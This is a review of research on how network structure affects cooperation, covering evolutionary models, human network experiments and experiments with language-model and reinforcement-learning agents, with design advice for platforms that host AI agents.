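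Where cooperators are placed in a network can matter more when some agents have many more connections than others. In *Connected cooperators and Trojan horses*, Brask and Brask (2019) simulated networks of 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators at the start, with an average of ten neighbours each. Giving cooperators the best-connected positions increased the final share of cooperators in networks with a few large hubs, but had almost no effect in networks where most agents had close to ten neighbours.

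The result changed when Brask and Brask rearranged the second kind of network so that well-connected agents were mostly linked to each other. Placing cooperators in exactly the best-connected half then raised cooperation substantially, because defection could not spread easily across the few links between clusters. But the gain disappeared if some defectors, the "Trojan horses" of the title, started inside the cooperators' clusters. A design that relies on a protected core of cooperators must therefore keep defectors out of it, which a platform that admits agents from many companies may be unable to do.

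### Improving cooperation without changing the connections

The task often fixes which agents are connected, so recent research has looked for ways to improve cooperation by changing how agents use the existing network.

In the usual model, a cooperator helps all its neighbours equally. *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations* (2025) instead searches for the best single recipient for each agent, and the critical ratio falls as the search proceeds. On a platform, this might mean telling each agent which neighbour to help first when it cannot help everyone.

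Other changes affect how agents decide whether to switch strategy. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) gives each individual its own tendency to compare itself with others and uses a search algorithm to find the best combination. This markedly reduced the critical ratio on every network tested, including one of collaborating firms and one of school friendships, though by different amounts. In *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025), agents also consider their own strategy when deciding whether to switch. This always lowers the critical ratio if all agents have the same number of neighbours and that number is at least three and less than half the population. In denser networks, which would otherwise favour spite, it makes cooperation possible if the effect is strong enough.

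These results give designers more options. An operator that configures all the agents could adjust how they respond to their neighbours, but the operator of an open marketplace, where other companies supply the agents, can usually influence only the connections and what agents see.

### Switching between networks

A platform can also alternate between networks on a schedule, whatever the agents do. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, found that this can help cooperation a great deal, even though it breaks up clusters of cooperators.

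The simplest example has two communities joined by one connection. One community is a star and the other is a complete graph, and they swap structures at each switch. With 17 or more agents, neither version of the network favours cooperation if it stays fixed. When each agent reconsiders its strategy about once between switches, the critical ratio is about 7 in large populations.

This happens because cooperators spread quickly in the star and lose ground more slowly in the complete community. On a fixed network, they take over the star but spread no further, and they lose it when a defector eventually reaches the hub. When the network switches, the star they have filled becomes a complete community, where they decline slowly, and the other half becomes a star, where they spread quickly. With repeated switching, they gain in whichever half is the star faster than they lose in the other.

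The effect was even larger in networks with more communities. One network had 1,200 agents in four stars and four complete communities, with every hub connected to every other. Its critical ratio was 188.1 when the network was fixed and 3.49 with switching. These figures assume that agents compare total rather than average payoffs, so they cannot be compared directly with those for joined stars.

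If switching is too slow, one strategy takes over before the next switch and the benefit is lost. In the two-community example, this happens when each agent reconsiders its strategy more than about 2.4*N* times between switches. Switching between two random networks without communities makes cooperation harder than on either network alone, because it breaks up the clusters without any offsetting benefit.

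Changes in overall density also hinder cooperation. Su and colleagues divided the connections of various networks into two sets and alternated between them. When one set held almost all the connections, the critical ratio was about twice as high as when the sets were equal, because defectors invaded during the dense periods. However, switching at irregular intervals, with rapid bursts between long stable periods, typically lowered the critical ratio by about 20%, because the stable periods gave clusters time to form.

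In these models, cooperation increased when dense and sparse communities changed places, but random reshuffling hindered it. Platform operators should therefore not assume that rotating agents between teams helps.

### If agents change strategy in other ways

All the critical ratios above depend on how agents change their behaviour. In the basic model, an agent reconsiders its strategy and then looks among its neighbours for one to copy. A model could instead choose a successful agent from the whole population first, then copy its strategy to a random neighbour. A platform would resemble this version if it copied the settings of its best-performing agents to the agents connected to them.

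With this rule, according to Richter, selection never favours cooperation on any graph where all agents have the same number of neighbours. A cooperator now competes directly with the neighbours it helps. The table for 100 agents would then have no critical ratio in any row. Some networks are less sensitive to this change, and Su and colleagues found that switching between dense and sparse communities still helped cooperation under the reversed order.

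Many other rules are possible. Szabó and Fáth point out in their review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, that the most suitable one depends on the situation. Copying successful strategies makes sense for animals that inherit behaviour, while people and firms may need a different learning rule.

The formulas are exact only when selection is weak, meaning that payoffs have very little influence on which agents are copied. Simulations by Allen and colleagues showed that they remain accurate when cooperating lowers an agent's chance of being copied by up to about 2.5%. An agent that compares its neighbours' results and reliably copies the best is far outside that range. For strong selection, no efficient method can work on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, so a designer has to simulate the particular network.

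Before relying on a critical ratio, the designer therefore has to find out whether the agents copy their neighbours and, if so, how strongly payoffs influence them.

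## Testing whether the agents respond to the network at all

A critical ratio is only a hypothesis for agents that run on language models, because they may not copy neighbours with higher payoffs, and their behaviour also depends on the model and its instructions. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents pay into a shared pool that would protect their savings from a possible catastrophe. Four of the five models paid in about the same amount at every level of risk above zero, and four paid in even when there was no risk and the money helped nobody. Telling the agents in one sentence that only their own payoff mattered cut these no-risk payments to almost nothing in two models, but barely changed them in another.

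### A test in which only the graph changes

To find out whether the network matters, a designer can run the same agents, with the same payoffs and prompts, on two or more graphs and compare how often they cooperate. Each agent should have the same number of neighbours on every graph. Matching only the average is not enough because an agent with more neighbours gives up more of its payoff when it cooperates and observes more agents' actions.

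The theory should also predict different results for the graphs being compared. A grid and a random graph of the same size, with four neighbours per agent, have the same critical ratio, so comparing them would not test the theory. A better comparison for 100 agents is a complete graph, which has no critical ratio, against the version in which each agent has about half its dealings with a regular partner, which has a ratio of 4.1. If the benefit is 8 times the cost, selection should favour cooperation only in the version with regular partners.

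The test also needs a control in which the platform reshuffles the connections every round but keeps each agent's number of neighbours the same. Reshuffling breaks up clusters of cooperators and gives agents little chance to repay a neighbour. If cooperation stays the same, lasting connections were not supporting it, although the number of neighbours might have been.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with the choices labelled "green" and "brown", so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. Nine models behaved very differently from one another on the same grid. The researchers then ran one of them, Llama 4, on a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each and on an uneven network of 604 agents with between 2 and 16 neighbours.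 The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Network | Fixed connections | Reshuffled every round |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Uneven network | 0.314 | 0.361 |

The agents cooperated slightly more on the grid when connections were fixed, as network reciprocity would predict, but slightly less on the uneven network. People in the original experiment cooperated more with fixed connections on both networks. The published comparison shows one run of each condition, so differences of about 0.05 are weak evidence either way.

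### Eight agents on four small models

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) let the connections change during play. Eight agents started with $1.00 each and played 16 rounds. To cooperate, an agent paid $0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour received $0.10. An agent without enough money to cooperate had to defect. After each round, agents could drop a neighbour or add a new one, so the experimenters controlled only the starting network.

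The experiments used three kinds of starting network. The first, a small-world network, begins as a ring in which each agent is connected to its nearest neighbors, and then some connections are moved to random agents. The second has hubs, which are agents with many more connections than most. In the third, every pair of agents is equally likely to be connected. The table gives the cooperation rates when all eight agents ran on the same model.

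| Model | Small-world | With hubs | Random | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Gemma3 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Phi3 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

On every network, the cooperation rates of the most and least cooperative models differed by at least 0.57. Changing the network changed the rate by 0.14 or less for three of the four models, but Gemma3's rate was four times as high on the random network as on the small-world one.

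Fardnia and colleagues also tested groups with two agents running each model. Overall cooperation rose from 0.66 on the small-world network to 0.76 on the random one, and they conclude that random structure dramatically improves cooperation. But nearly all of the increase came from Gemma3, whose cooperation rose from 0.44 to 0.81, while Llama3's fell from 0.97 to 0.87.

Even for Gemma3, the shape of the network may not be the cause. In the mixed groups, agents began with an average of 6.25 of a possible seven neighbours on the small-world network, but only 2.5 on the random one. Cooperating with every neighbour therefore cost two and a half times as much per round on the small-world network. An agent that receives nothing back can keep cooperating for three rounds if it has six neighbours, or ten rounds if it has two. The networks also became more alike during play, as agents on the random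 network doubled their average number of neighbours to five.

Mistral's perfect score is not evidence that any of the networks promoted cooperation, because its agents would probably have cooperated anywhere. The benefit was only twice the cost, and the evolutionary model would predict defection at that ratio. For eight agents on a fixed ring, the critical ratio is 3, and if each has four or more neighbours, no ratio is high enough.

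The instructions also had a large effect. Agents cooperated at a rate of 0.65 with a neutral prompt, 0.89 when told to maximize their own wealth and 0.93 when told to maximize society's wealth. Agents told to maximize their own wealth may have cooperated more than those with a neutral prompt because they expected cooperation to help them keep their partners, but the experiment did not test this.

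Fardnia and colleagues do not state how many runs they averaged or how much the runs varied, and the four models are older and much smaller than those now available. Their results are good evidence that a designer can't test one model and assume another will behave the same way, but they are not enough to recommend random networks or to predict how current models would respond.

### Fifty agents with personalities

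*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used more agents and fixed connections. Fifty agents ran on a small version of Llama, and each had one of 16 personality types written into its prompt. For 20 rounds, they played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour, choosing separately for each one. In every network, agents had about four neighbours on average. Qiu repeated the experiment with three random seeds, which determine chance features such as who gets which personality. The table shows the share of connections on which both agents cooperated.

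| Network | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (exactly four neighbours each) | 0.478 | 0.646 | 0.521 |
| Small-world, few random connections | 0.456 | 0.627 | 0.510 |
| Small-world, many random connections | 0.367 | 0.581 | 0.478 |
| With hubs | 0.420 | 0.545 | 0.455 |

Cooperation varied more with the seed than with the network. The regular network's cooperation rate varied by 0.17 between seeds, while the best and worst networks with the same seed differed by at most 0.11. But the regular network had the highest rate with every seed, and again with 100 and 300 agents, which suggests a small but real effect for this model. With Gemma, cooperation was much lower and the network with hubs did best, at 0.182 compared with 0.143 for the regular network.

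Qiu attributes the pattern to clustering, arguing that tightly knit neighbourhoods protect cooperators and that random shortcuts expose them to defection. The network measurements do not support this. The regular network had the least clustering of the four (0.090), while the first small-world network had more clustering (0.343) and longer paths between agents. A better explanation may be that the other networks gave some agents more neighbours than others. In four of the five comparisons with Llama, cooperation fell steadily from the regular network, through the two small-world networks, to the one with hubs.

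Cooperation depended more on which agents occupied the hubs than on the choice of network. The cooperation rate was 67.5% when the best-connected 10% of agents had a warm, sociable personality, and 28.0% when they had a commanding, goal-driven one. The agents also relied heavily on one line in the prompt, which gave the share of their neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. Removing that line reduced cooperation from about 45% to about 25% on all the networks.

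### A stronger model and a search task

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) came closer to changing only the graph. It used a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and eight graphs of 16 agents, in which each agent had exactly three neighbours. The agents searched a map for the spot with the highest payoff and could see where their neighbours had looked and what they had found. This tests whether agents respond to a graph, but not whether they cooperate, since they lost nothing by sharing.

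With the standard prompt, the graph had no significant effect across 480 games, because agents began at the centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases and so neighbours had nothing new to show each other. With an added sentence telling agents to choose their first spot at random, groups did better on graphs with shorter paths, by up to about 3 points out of 100. The added sentence itself raised the average payoff by more than 9 points.

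The agents copied their neighbours' positions in 77% of choices with the standard prompt, but copying correlated only weakly with earnings (0.25, compared with 0.69 for people in an earlier version of the experiment). Frequent copying alone therefore does not justify using a critical ratio.

Ilami and Heydari found the opposite of what network reciprocity predicts. They kept the number of connections the same and changed only the pattern of who could see whose past actions. The pattern made no difference in games where individual and group interests agreed, but it always did in games where they conflicted. In those games, the worst pattern was separate groups with few links between them, which the theory expects to protect cooperation. They attribute this to their agents changing behaviour by reacting to what they saw rather than through selection.

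### Programs that learn from their own rewards

Some agents learn by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that bring high rewards, and don't need to know what their neighbours earn. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 such learners on 300 graphs, with the benefit of cooperation set at five times its cost. On random graphs, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once each pair of agents had more than a 20% chance of being connected (about six neighbours per agent).

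Having few neighbours also favours cooperation in the evolutionary model, but for a different reason. A learner discovers that cooperation is more rewarding by repeatedly meeting opponents that punish defection. If it has many neighbours, its next opponent is more likely to use a different strategy, so it learns this less well.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents that shared one neural network. Cooperation was almost identical on a grid, a modular network and a random network, each with exactly four neighbours per agent. It started fairly high and collapsed as the agents tried more random actions during training. The benefit was again five times the cost, above the critical ratio of about 4 for all three networks, so a designer could not have predicted the collapse from the ratio.

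Cooperation on a small-world network was low throughout. Weng and Lee attribute this to the network's long-range connections, but the random network has those too. As in Qiu's experiment, agents on the small-world network still had four neighbours on average, but some had more than others, and this unevenness may have lowered cooperation.

### When the network makes no difference

If the agents cooperate equally on every graph, the test may have missed an effect, because agents that always cooperate, like Mistral's, have no room to improve. The designer can adjust the payoffs until the agents cooperate only some of the time, and check whether they stop cooperating when it helps nobody. Asking the agents which choice has the higher payoff can't replace this test, because several of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested could identify it but hardly changed what they did.

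The agents may also lack the information they need to respond. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), agents running on Gemma rarely changed their opinions until the prompt described the mix of opinions around them. A designer who finds no effect should therefore check what each agent sees of its neighbours and whether all the agents begin by doing the same thing, as in the search task.

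There may also have been too few runs. If results vary between seeds as much as Qiu's did, detecting a difference of 0.05 between two graphs would take roughly 50 runs on each. Using the same seeds on both graphs could reduce this to fewer than ten, because much of the variation affects both equally. These are rough estimates from three seeds, but they show why one run per graph is not enough.

If there is still no effect after these checks, the designer can choose the network for other reasons, such as cost, and rely on instructions or records to encourage cooperation. The result applies only to the behaviour tested. Passaro and colleagues found, for example, that network structure does affect how language-model agents settle on a shared word. The designer should also test whether the network affects the kinds of cooperation it is meant to prevent, because agents that ignore the network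 when they share work may respond to it when they set prices.

### When the result depends on the model

A company that supplies all the agents can choose the graph that works best with its model, then repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. The operator of an open marketplace doesn't know which models will join, so comparing graphs by their worst results is safer. In the table for the four small models, the lowest cooperation rate is 0.19 on the small-world network, 0.40 on the network with hubs and 0.43 on the random network. By this standard the small-world network is a poor choice, even though Llama3 and Mistral cooperated perfectly on it.

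The marketplace also needs to test mixtures of models. In the shared-pool game, groups of six Gemini agents always reached their target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with a Qwen agent, which usually stopped contributing in the last round, the groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

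## Choosing between fixed and changeable connections

Once designers know how the agents respond to a network, they next decide whether its connections stay fixed or can change during use. Experiments with language-model agents that change their connections are still few and small, so the best evidence comes from experiments with people. More than 5,000 people have played cooperation games on networks, mostly online and for real money.

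In most of these games, players make one choice per round that applies to every neighbour. They cannot help one neighbour and refuse another.

### Fixed networks that made no difference

*Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010) tested five fixed networks of 24 people. Everyone had five neighbours, but clustering ranged from 1.00 on a network of four separate groups to 0.09 on a random one. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The software multiplied each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and their neighbours. Over 23 games, contributions declined similarly on every network, with no significant difference between networks in any round.

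Suri and Watts then replaced four players in each game with programs that either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People contributed more next to a generous program and less next to a selfish one. When neighbours were also connected to each other, their contributions became more alike, but this could lower contributions as easily as raise them, so clustering had no overall effect. Generosity also did not spread beyond the programs' immediate neighbours. People next to two generous programs contributed less than people next to one, perhaps because free-riding had become more tempting.

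In the largest experiment on fixed networks, reported in *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) placed 1,229 players on a grid and on an uneven network with hubs. Cooperation reached the same level on both networks. The researchers judged this level comparable to what others had found in unstructured populations, although their own players cooperated more with fixed connections than with reshuffled ones. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues later repeated the experiment with language-model agents.

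### When a fixed network does support cooperation

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) suspected that earlier experiments had used combinations of payoffs and networks for which theory predicts that cooperation would fail. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, they tested the theory's rule for large populations, that cooperation requires a benefit-to-cost ratio greater than the number of neighbours, on rings in which each player was connected to the nearest players on either side.

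Their first experiment had 109 participants at Yale, in groups of about eight. Each player had two neighbours on a ring, and the benefit of cooperating was six times the cost. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed, but declined when the software reshuffled them every round.

The second experiment had 1,163 online participants, who played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. Players had two, four or six neighbours, and the benefit of cooperating was two, four or six times the cost, which makes nine combinations. Taken together, the three combinations in which this ratio was greater than the number of neighbours had stable cooperation in the second half of the game, while cooperation continued to decline in the other six. It also declined in the three favourable combinations when the researchers reshuffled the players.

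These groups were small enough for the stricter finite-population formula to matter. For 24 players, it gives a critical ratio of 2.2 with two neighbours, 5.5 with four and 11 with six. All three favourable combinations also pass this test, so the results fit both versions of the theory.

The players' positions also changed as the theory predicts. In the favourable combinations, cooperators soon had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. In the other combinations, cooperators did not cluster in this way, and defectors earned more.

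This result may explain most of the earlier failures. Rand and colleagues list eight previous experiments, and in six of them the ratio was no higher than the number of neighbours. The game Suri and Watts used was equivalent to a ratio of 2.67, and their players had five neighbours. The theory therefore predicts that cooperation would fail on all five of their networks, so differences in clustering would have little effect.

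The other two experiments are harder to explain. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used payoffs equivalent to a ratio of 5.67, well above the number of neighbours each player had on their grid (four) or the average on their uneven network (about three), yet cooperation was not stable. Rand and colleagues reply that this experiment ran each network only once and that its high-school players may have experimented more than older players would. In the remaining experiment, players had to work out the payoffs by trial and error.

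Such experimenting matters because a player who tries out defection can break up a cluster of cooperators. In the 2014 study, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time in the favourable combinations and 14.1% in the others. According to the theory, a switching rate of 5.1% raises the ratio required for cooperation to 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. These explanations for the two exceptions are reasonable, but Rand and colleagues proposed them after the results were known, and nobody has yet confirmed them by rerunning those experiments without the suspected flaws.

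### Copying high earners or returning favours

A designer who wants to use this rule also needs to know why it works for people. In the evolutionary model, players copy neighbours who earn more, and Rand and colleagues showed their players what each neighbour had earned. Several of the earlier experiments did not show players this information, so Rand and colleagues would not expect stable cooperation in them even with a high enough ratio.

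Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, doubt that copying is the reason. They point out that people in experiments tend to return cooperation rather than compare earnings, and that copying a successful neighbour can be a mistake if that neighbour has different partners. In their model, cooperators stop dealing with a neighbour who exploits them, then try again some rounds later. Players choose between this strategy and constant defection by predicting which will earn more over several future rounds.

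If players look ahead indefinitely, a cooperator continues to cooperate when

*b*/*c* > 1 + (*k* / *k*꜀) × *P* / (1 − *P*)

Here *k* is the player's number of neighbours, *k*꜀ is how many of them cooperate, and *P* is the chance that a permanently defecting neighbour will exploit the player in a given future round. With four neighbours, one of whom cooperates, the ratio must be above 5 if *P* is 0.5, but only above about 1.4 if *P* is 0.1. Cooperation becomes much easier if players can avoid most exploitation. Players who look only one round ahead always defect.

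This model leads to a rule similar to the one Rand and colleagues tested, in which the ratio must exceed a measure of how many connections players have. But the two explanations suggest different designs. A platform should show what neighbours earn if people copy high earners, whereas showing what neighbours did is enough if people return favours. The 2014 experiment showed players both, so it cannot settle which explanation is right.

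### Letting people change partners

A player who stops dealing with an exploiter for a while has in effect cut their connection. Changeable networks let players cut connections openly and find new partners.

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, compared fixed networks with networks that changed at one of two speeds. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, describe the design in detail. Groups averaged 20 people, and each pair had a 20% chance of being connected at the start. Cooperators gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 100. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another.

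In the changeable networks, the software picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round. One member of each chosen pair learned what the other had done in the last round, and could then cut their connection or create one if they had none. Cooperation declined in the fixed networks and in those where 10% of pairs could change, but remained stable in those where 30% could.

The ratio of benefit to cost in this game was only 2, below the average of 3.25 neighbours that players had on the fixed networks, so cooperation should have failed there, and it did. At the same ratio, cooperation continued when players could change partners. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that players who had at first refused to donate were about twice as willing to cooperate after others had shut them out.

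Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave players more control. Groups of 24 played for 12 rounds, and everyone started with five neighbours. At each opportunity to update their connections, players could make one, three or five changes and choose whom to approach or leave. They could cut a connection on their own but needed the other player's consent to create one. When opportunities came every round or every three rounds, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then fell rapidly near the end. Only 108 people took part in the 94 games, many of them repeatedly, so the players were more experienced than most.

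Changing agents' connections is not enough by itself to promote cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move around a grid with empty spaces, which changed their neighbours but did not let them pick particular partners. Moving had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds because the players at the edges stopped tolerating exploitation. A simulation in *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks* (Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni, 2010) supports this distinction between changing partners and choosing them. Its agents were based on the behaviour of 108 people in a trust experiment, and cooperation increased substantially only when agents could select their partners. Fixed networks of different shapes did about as well as random ones.

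### Why cutting a connection works

On a fixed network, a player who makes one choice for all neighbours cannot punish a defector without hurting the other neighbours. Suppose a player has four neighbours, one of whom defects, and that cooperation gives each neighbour 2 points. If the player defects in return, the defector loses 2 points, but the three neighbours who cooperated lose 6 between them, and they may then retaliate too. If the player instead cuts the connection to the defector, the defector still loses 2 points and the others lose nothing.

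Software agents can often treat each partner differently, so they may already be able to punish one without hurting the rest. Letting them cut connections could still help them cooperate. *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011) reports an experiment in which people played a separate game with each partner. They still cooperated more when they could break connections, and they mostly broke connections to defectors.

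Jordan and colleagues suggest that people in a fast-changing network may also cooperate because they hope to attract better partners, even when their current neighbours defect.

But people do not always cut connections to defectors. In Wang and colleagues' first games, only 10% of changes were cuts, and when players could make changes every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' requests to connect. The payoffs explain why. The table shows what a player earned from each connection in these games and in a later set with modified payoffs.

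| Connection | Original payoff | Modified payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Player cooperates, neighbour defects | −1 | −5 |
| Player defects, neighbour cooperates | 7 | 7 |
| Both defect | 1 | −1 |
| No connection | 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, a cooperator gained 4 points a round by connecting to another cooperator and saved only 1 by leaving a defector. A player with a limited number of changes therefore did better by adding connections than by cutting them. Two defectors also earned more by staying connected than by separating. In games with three or five changes per round, almost everyone was connected to everyone else by the fourth round. When defection appeared later, cooperators mostly started to defect too instead of cutting connections, and cooperation collapsed.

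With the modified payoffs, players saved more points by cutting a connection to a defector than they gained by adding one to a cooperator, and defectors lost points by staying connected to each other. Cuts rose to 22% of all connection changes. In seven of nine games, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds.

Under the theory of fixed networks, these two games are nearly the same. A formula that Rand and colleagues used in 2014 converts their payoffs into an equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio, which is 2.2 for the original payoffs and 2.4 for the modified ones. The formula depends only on differences between payoffs, but when players can leave, it also matters whether a bad connection is worse than none.

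A platform could change this by charging more than 1.5 points per connection per round. Applied to the original payoffs, this fee would make leaving a defector worth more than gaining a cooperator, and two defectors would lose points by staying connected. The equivalent ratio would remain 2.2. But Wang and colleagues did not test a fee, and it would reduce what cooperators earn from each other.

These games also give a reason not to calculate a critical ratio for a starting network that agents can change. A complete graph has no critical ratio, yet people cooperated at high rates for several rounds on networks that were almost complete. They probably cooperated because they could gain or lose partners, rather than because of where cooperators were in the network.

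### How often connections should change

Experiments have produced different results on how often players should be able to change their connections. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis found a benefit when 30% of pairs could change each round but not when 10% could, which suggested a threshold. Wang and colleagues found no threshold. One change every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly, and more frequent changes added progressively less. Only the schedule that gave players a single opportunity to change connections in the whole game had little effect.

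In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado and colleagues (2013) found that connections can also change too fast. Among the 1,529 people they studied in 90 networks, cooperation was highest at an intermediate speed. In *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) summarize the reasons. If chances to change connections are rare, people keep many connections, including those to defectors. If chances are very frequent, defectors reconnect faster than cooperators can get away from them, and cooperators start to defect in response.

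Wang and colleagues saw no such decline, even when each player could change all 23 possible connections every round. In their game, a defector could reconnect only if the other player agreed. This requirement may have protected cooperators, but no experiment has directly compared the two rules when connections change quickly.

In their own experiment, Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between slowly and quickly changing connections. Groups of 12 students played for at least 25 rounds, and either 9% or 50% of pairs could change their connection in each round. The researchers measured cooperation as the share of all 66 possible pairs who were connected and both meant to cooperate. This share was 25.5% with slow changes and 28.5% with fast ones.

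A designer has good reason to allow some change in connections but much less reason to maximize it. The right speed for people also depends on how many chances they have to change connections relative to how often they play, so a speed measured in days or seconds would mean little for agents that complete thousands of transactions an hour.

### What players need to know about each other

Players have to know who the defectors are to leave them. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson reported in 2018 that people in changeable networks cooperated even without information about others' reputations. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) replied with an article titled *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*.

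In the disputed experiment, players started with an average of four neighbours and played for 16 rounds. Cooperators paid 50 units to give a partner 100. After each round, players could cut a connection, propose a new one and respond to proposals. In the condition without reputations, they knew nothing about potential new partners. Cooperation still rose to almost 100% within two or three rounds, as it did in the conditions where players could see reputations.

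Cuesta and colleagues object that these players did know what each current partner had done in the last round, both when choosing whether to cooperate and when deciding which connection to cut. They regard this as a reputation, because defectors could expect to lose their partners. In their own earlier experiment, which included a condition with no information, cooperation declined rapidly. The table compares what players could see of each other's choices.

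| Experiment | When choosing whether to cooperate | When cutting a connection | When adding a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, 2011 | Neighbours' last choices | The other player's last choice | The other player's last choice |
| Wang and colleagues, 2012 | Everyone's last five choices | Everyone's last five choices | Everyone's last five choices |
| Melamed and colleagues, 2018, without reputations | Neighbours' last choices | Neighbours' last choices | Nothing |
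| Cuesta and colleagues' earlier experiment, without information | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a reputation. Their results are compatible if players need to know how their own partners behaved but can manage without records of strangers. An AI agent will often know whether a partner delivered what it promised, so a platform mainly has to decide whether to publish that partner's record to agents that have never dealt with it.

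The evidence on that question is unclear. Gallo and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Gallo and Yan as showing that knowing everyone's record is crucial for high cooperation. Cuesta and colleagues cite the same experiment to support their view that some information is necessary but more does not especially help. If a platform provides records, it should probably not charge for them, since *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that costly information can hurt cooperation in changeable networks.

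Errors that hide players' intentions can harm cooperation more than slow changes to connections do. In half of the groups that Gallo and colleagues studied, the software reversed each player's choice with a probability of 15%. Other players saw the resulting action but not the intended one. With these errors, the share of pairs who were connected and meant to cooperate fell from 25.5% to 14.4% when connections changed slowly, and from 28.5% to 19.8% when they changed quickly.

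Players in these groups gave each other the benefit of the doubt. With fast changes, they were less likely to cut connections to people with poor records and more likely to propose new ones, so defectors remained among the cooperators. Players were also less likely to answer defection with defection, and some took advantage of the uncertainty by defecting after building a good record. The same could happen on a platform where a failed software call looks like a refusal to help. Recording why a task failed might prevent some of this, provided agents cannot report their refusals as failures.

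### Platforms that recommend connections

A platform can also suggest which connections to make or cut, as social networks already do for people. In *Interdisciplinary Case Study*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) describe more than five years of work on whether AI can help groups of people cooperate. That work led to an experiment in which they placed cooperative bots throughout networks of people to encourage cooperators to cluster.

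McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, instead trained a planner, a neural network designed to process graphs, to find its own way of raising cooperation. Each round, the planner receives the connections and every player's last choice, then recommends connections to create or cut. It trained on many repeated games with simulated players, starting with random recommendations and gradually learning by trial and error which ones led to more cooperation.

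McKee and colleagues then tested the trained planner on groups of 16 real people, who played for 15 rounds. Cooperating cost $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10, and players could reject any recommendation. They compared the planner with three alternatives. One made no recommendations, and another recommended changes to a random 30% of pairs each round. The third followed Shirado and Christakis in separating cooperators from defectors and then connecting cooperators to each other, along with a few random changes. Across all groups, the cooperation rate averaged 69.5% at the start.

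| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering of cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Only the trained planner increased cooperation during the game. Cooperation declined with random recommendations, even though they offered changes to the same share of pairs as the fast condition in the 2011 experiment, where cooperation had stayed stable. This is another reason not to rely on frequent change alone.

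The planner treated defectors in an unusual way. It almost always recommended connecting two cooperators and cutting a connection between two defectors. But when a cooperator and a defector were not connected, it recommended connecting them 58% of the time. It did this more often early in the game, and later increasingly recommended cutting connections between cooperators and defectors to protect the cooperators.

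As a result, cooperators formed a well-connected core, while defectors mostly ended up at the edge, with a few neighbours who nearly all cooperated. Jordan and colleagues' analysis suggests this might encourage defectors to cooperate, because defectors in the 2011 experiment were more likely to start cooperating if a larger share of their neighbours did. With few neighbours, defectors also had fewer people to exploit and would have paid less to cooperate.

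Under the planner's recommendations, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so the players who switched to cooperation probably did so for reasons other than money. AI agents that only maximize their own payoffs might stay at the edge of the network and keep exploiting their generous neighbours. Separating defectors could work better for such agents, even though it did worse with people.

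A platform building its own planner would have to train it on simulations of the agents it hosts and update it when those agents change. It would also have to choose the planner's goal carefully, because a planner rewarded only for cooperation would recommend connections that help sellers keep prices high as readily as ones that help agents share work.

### Setting the rules for AI agents

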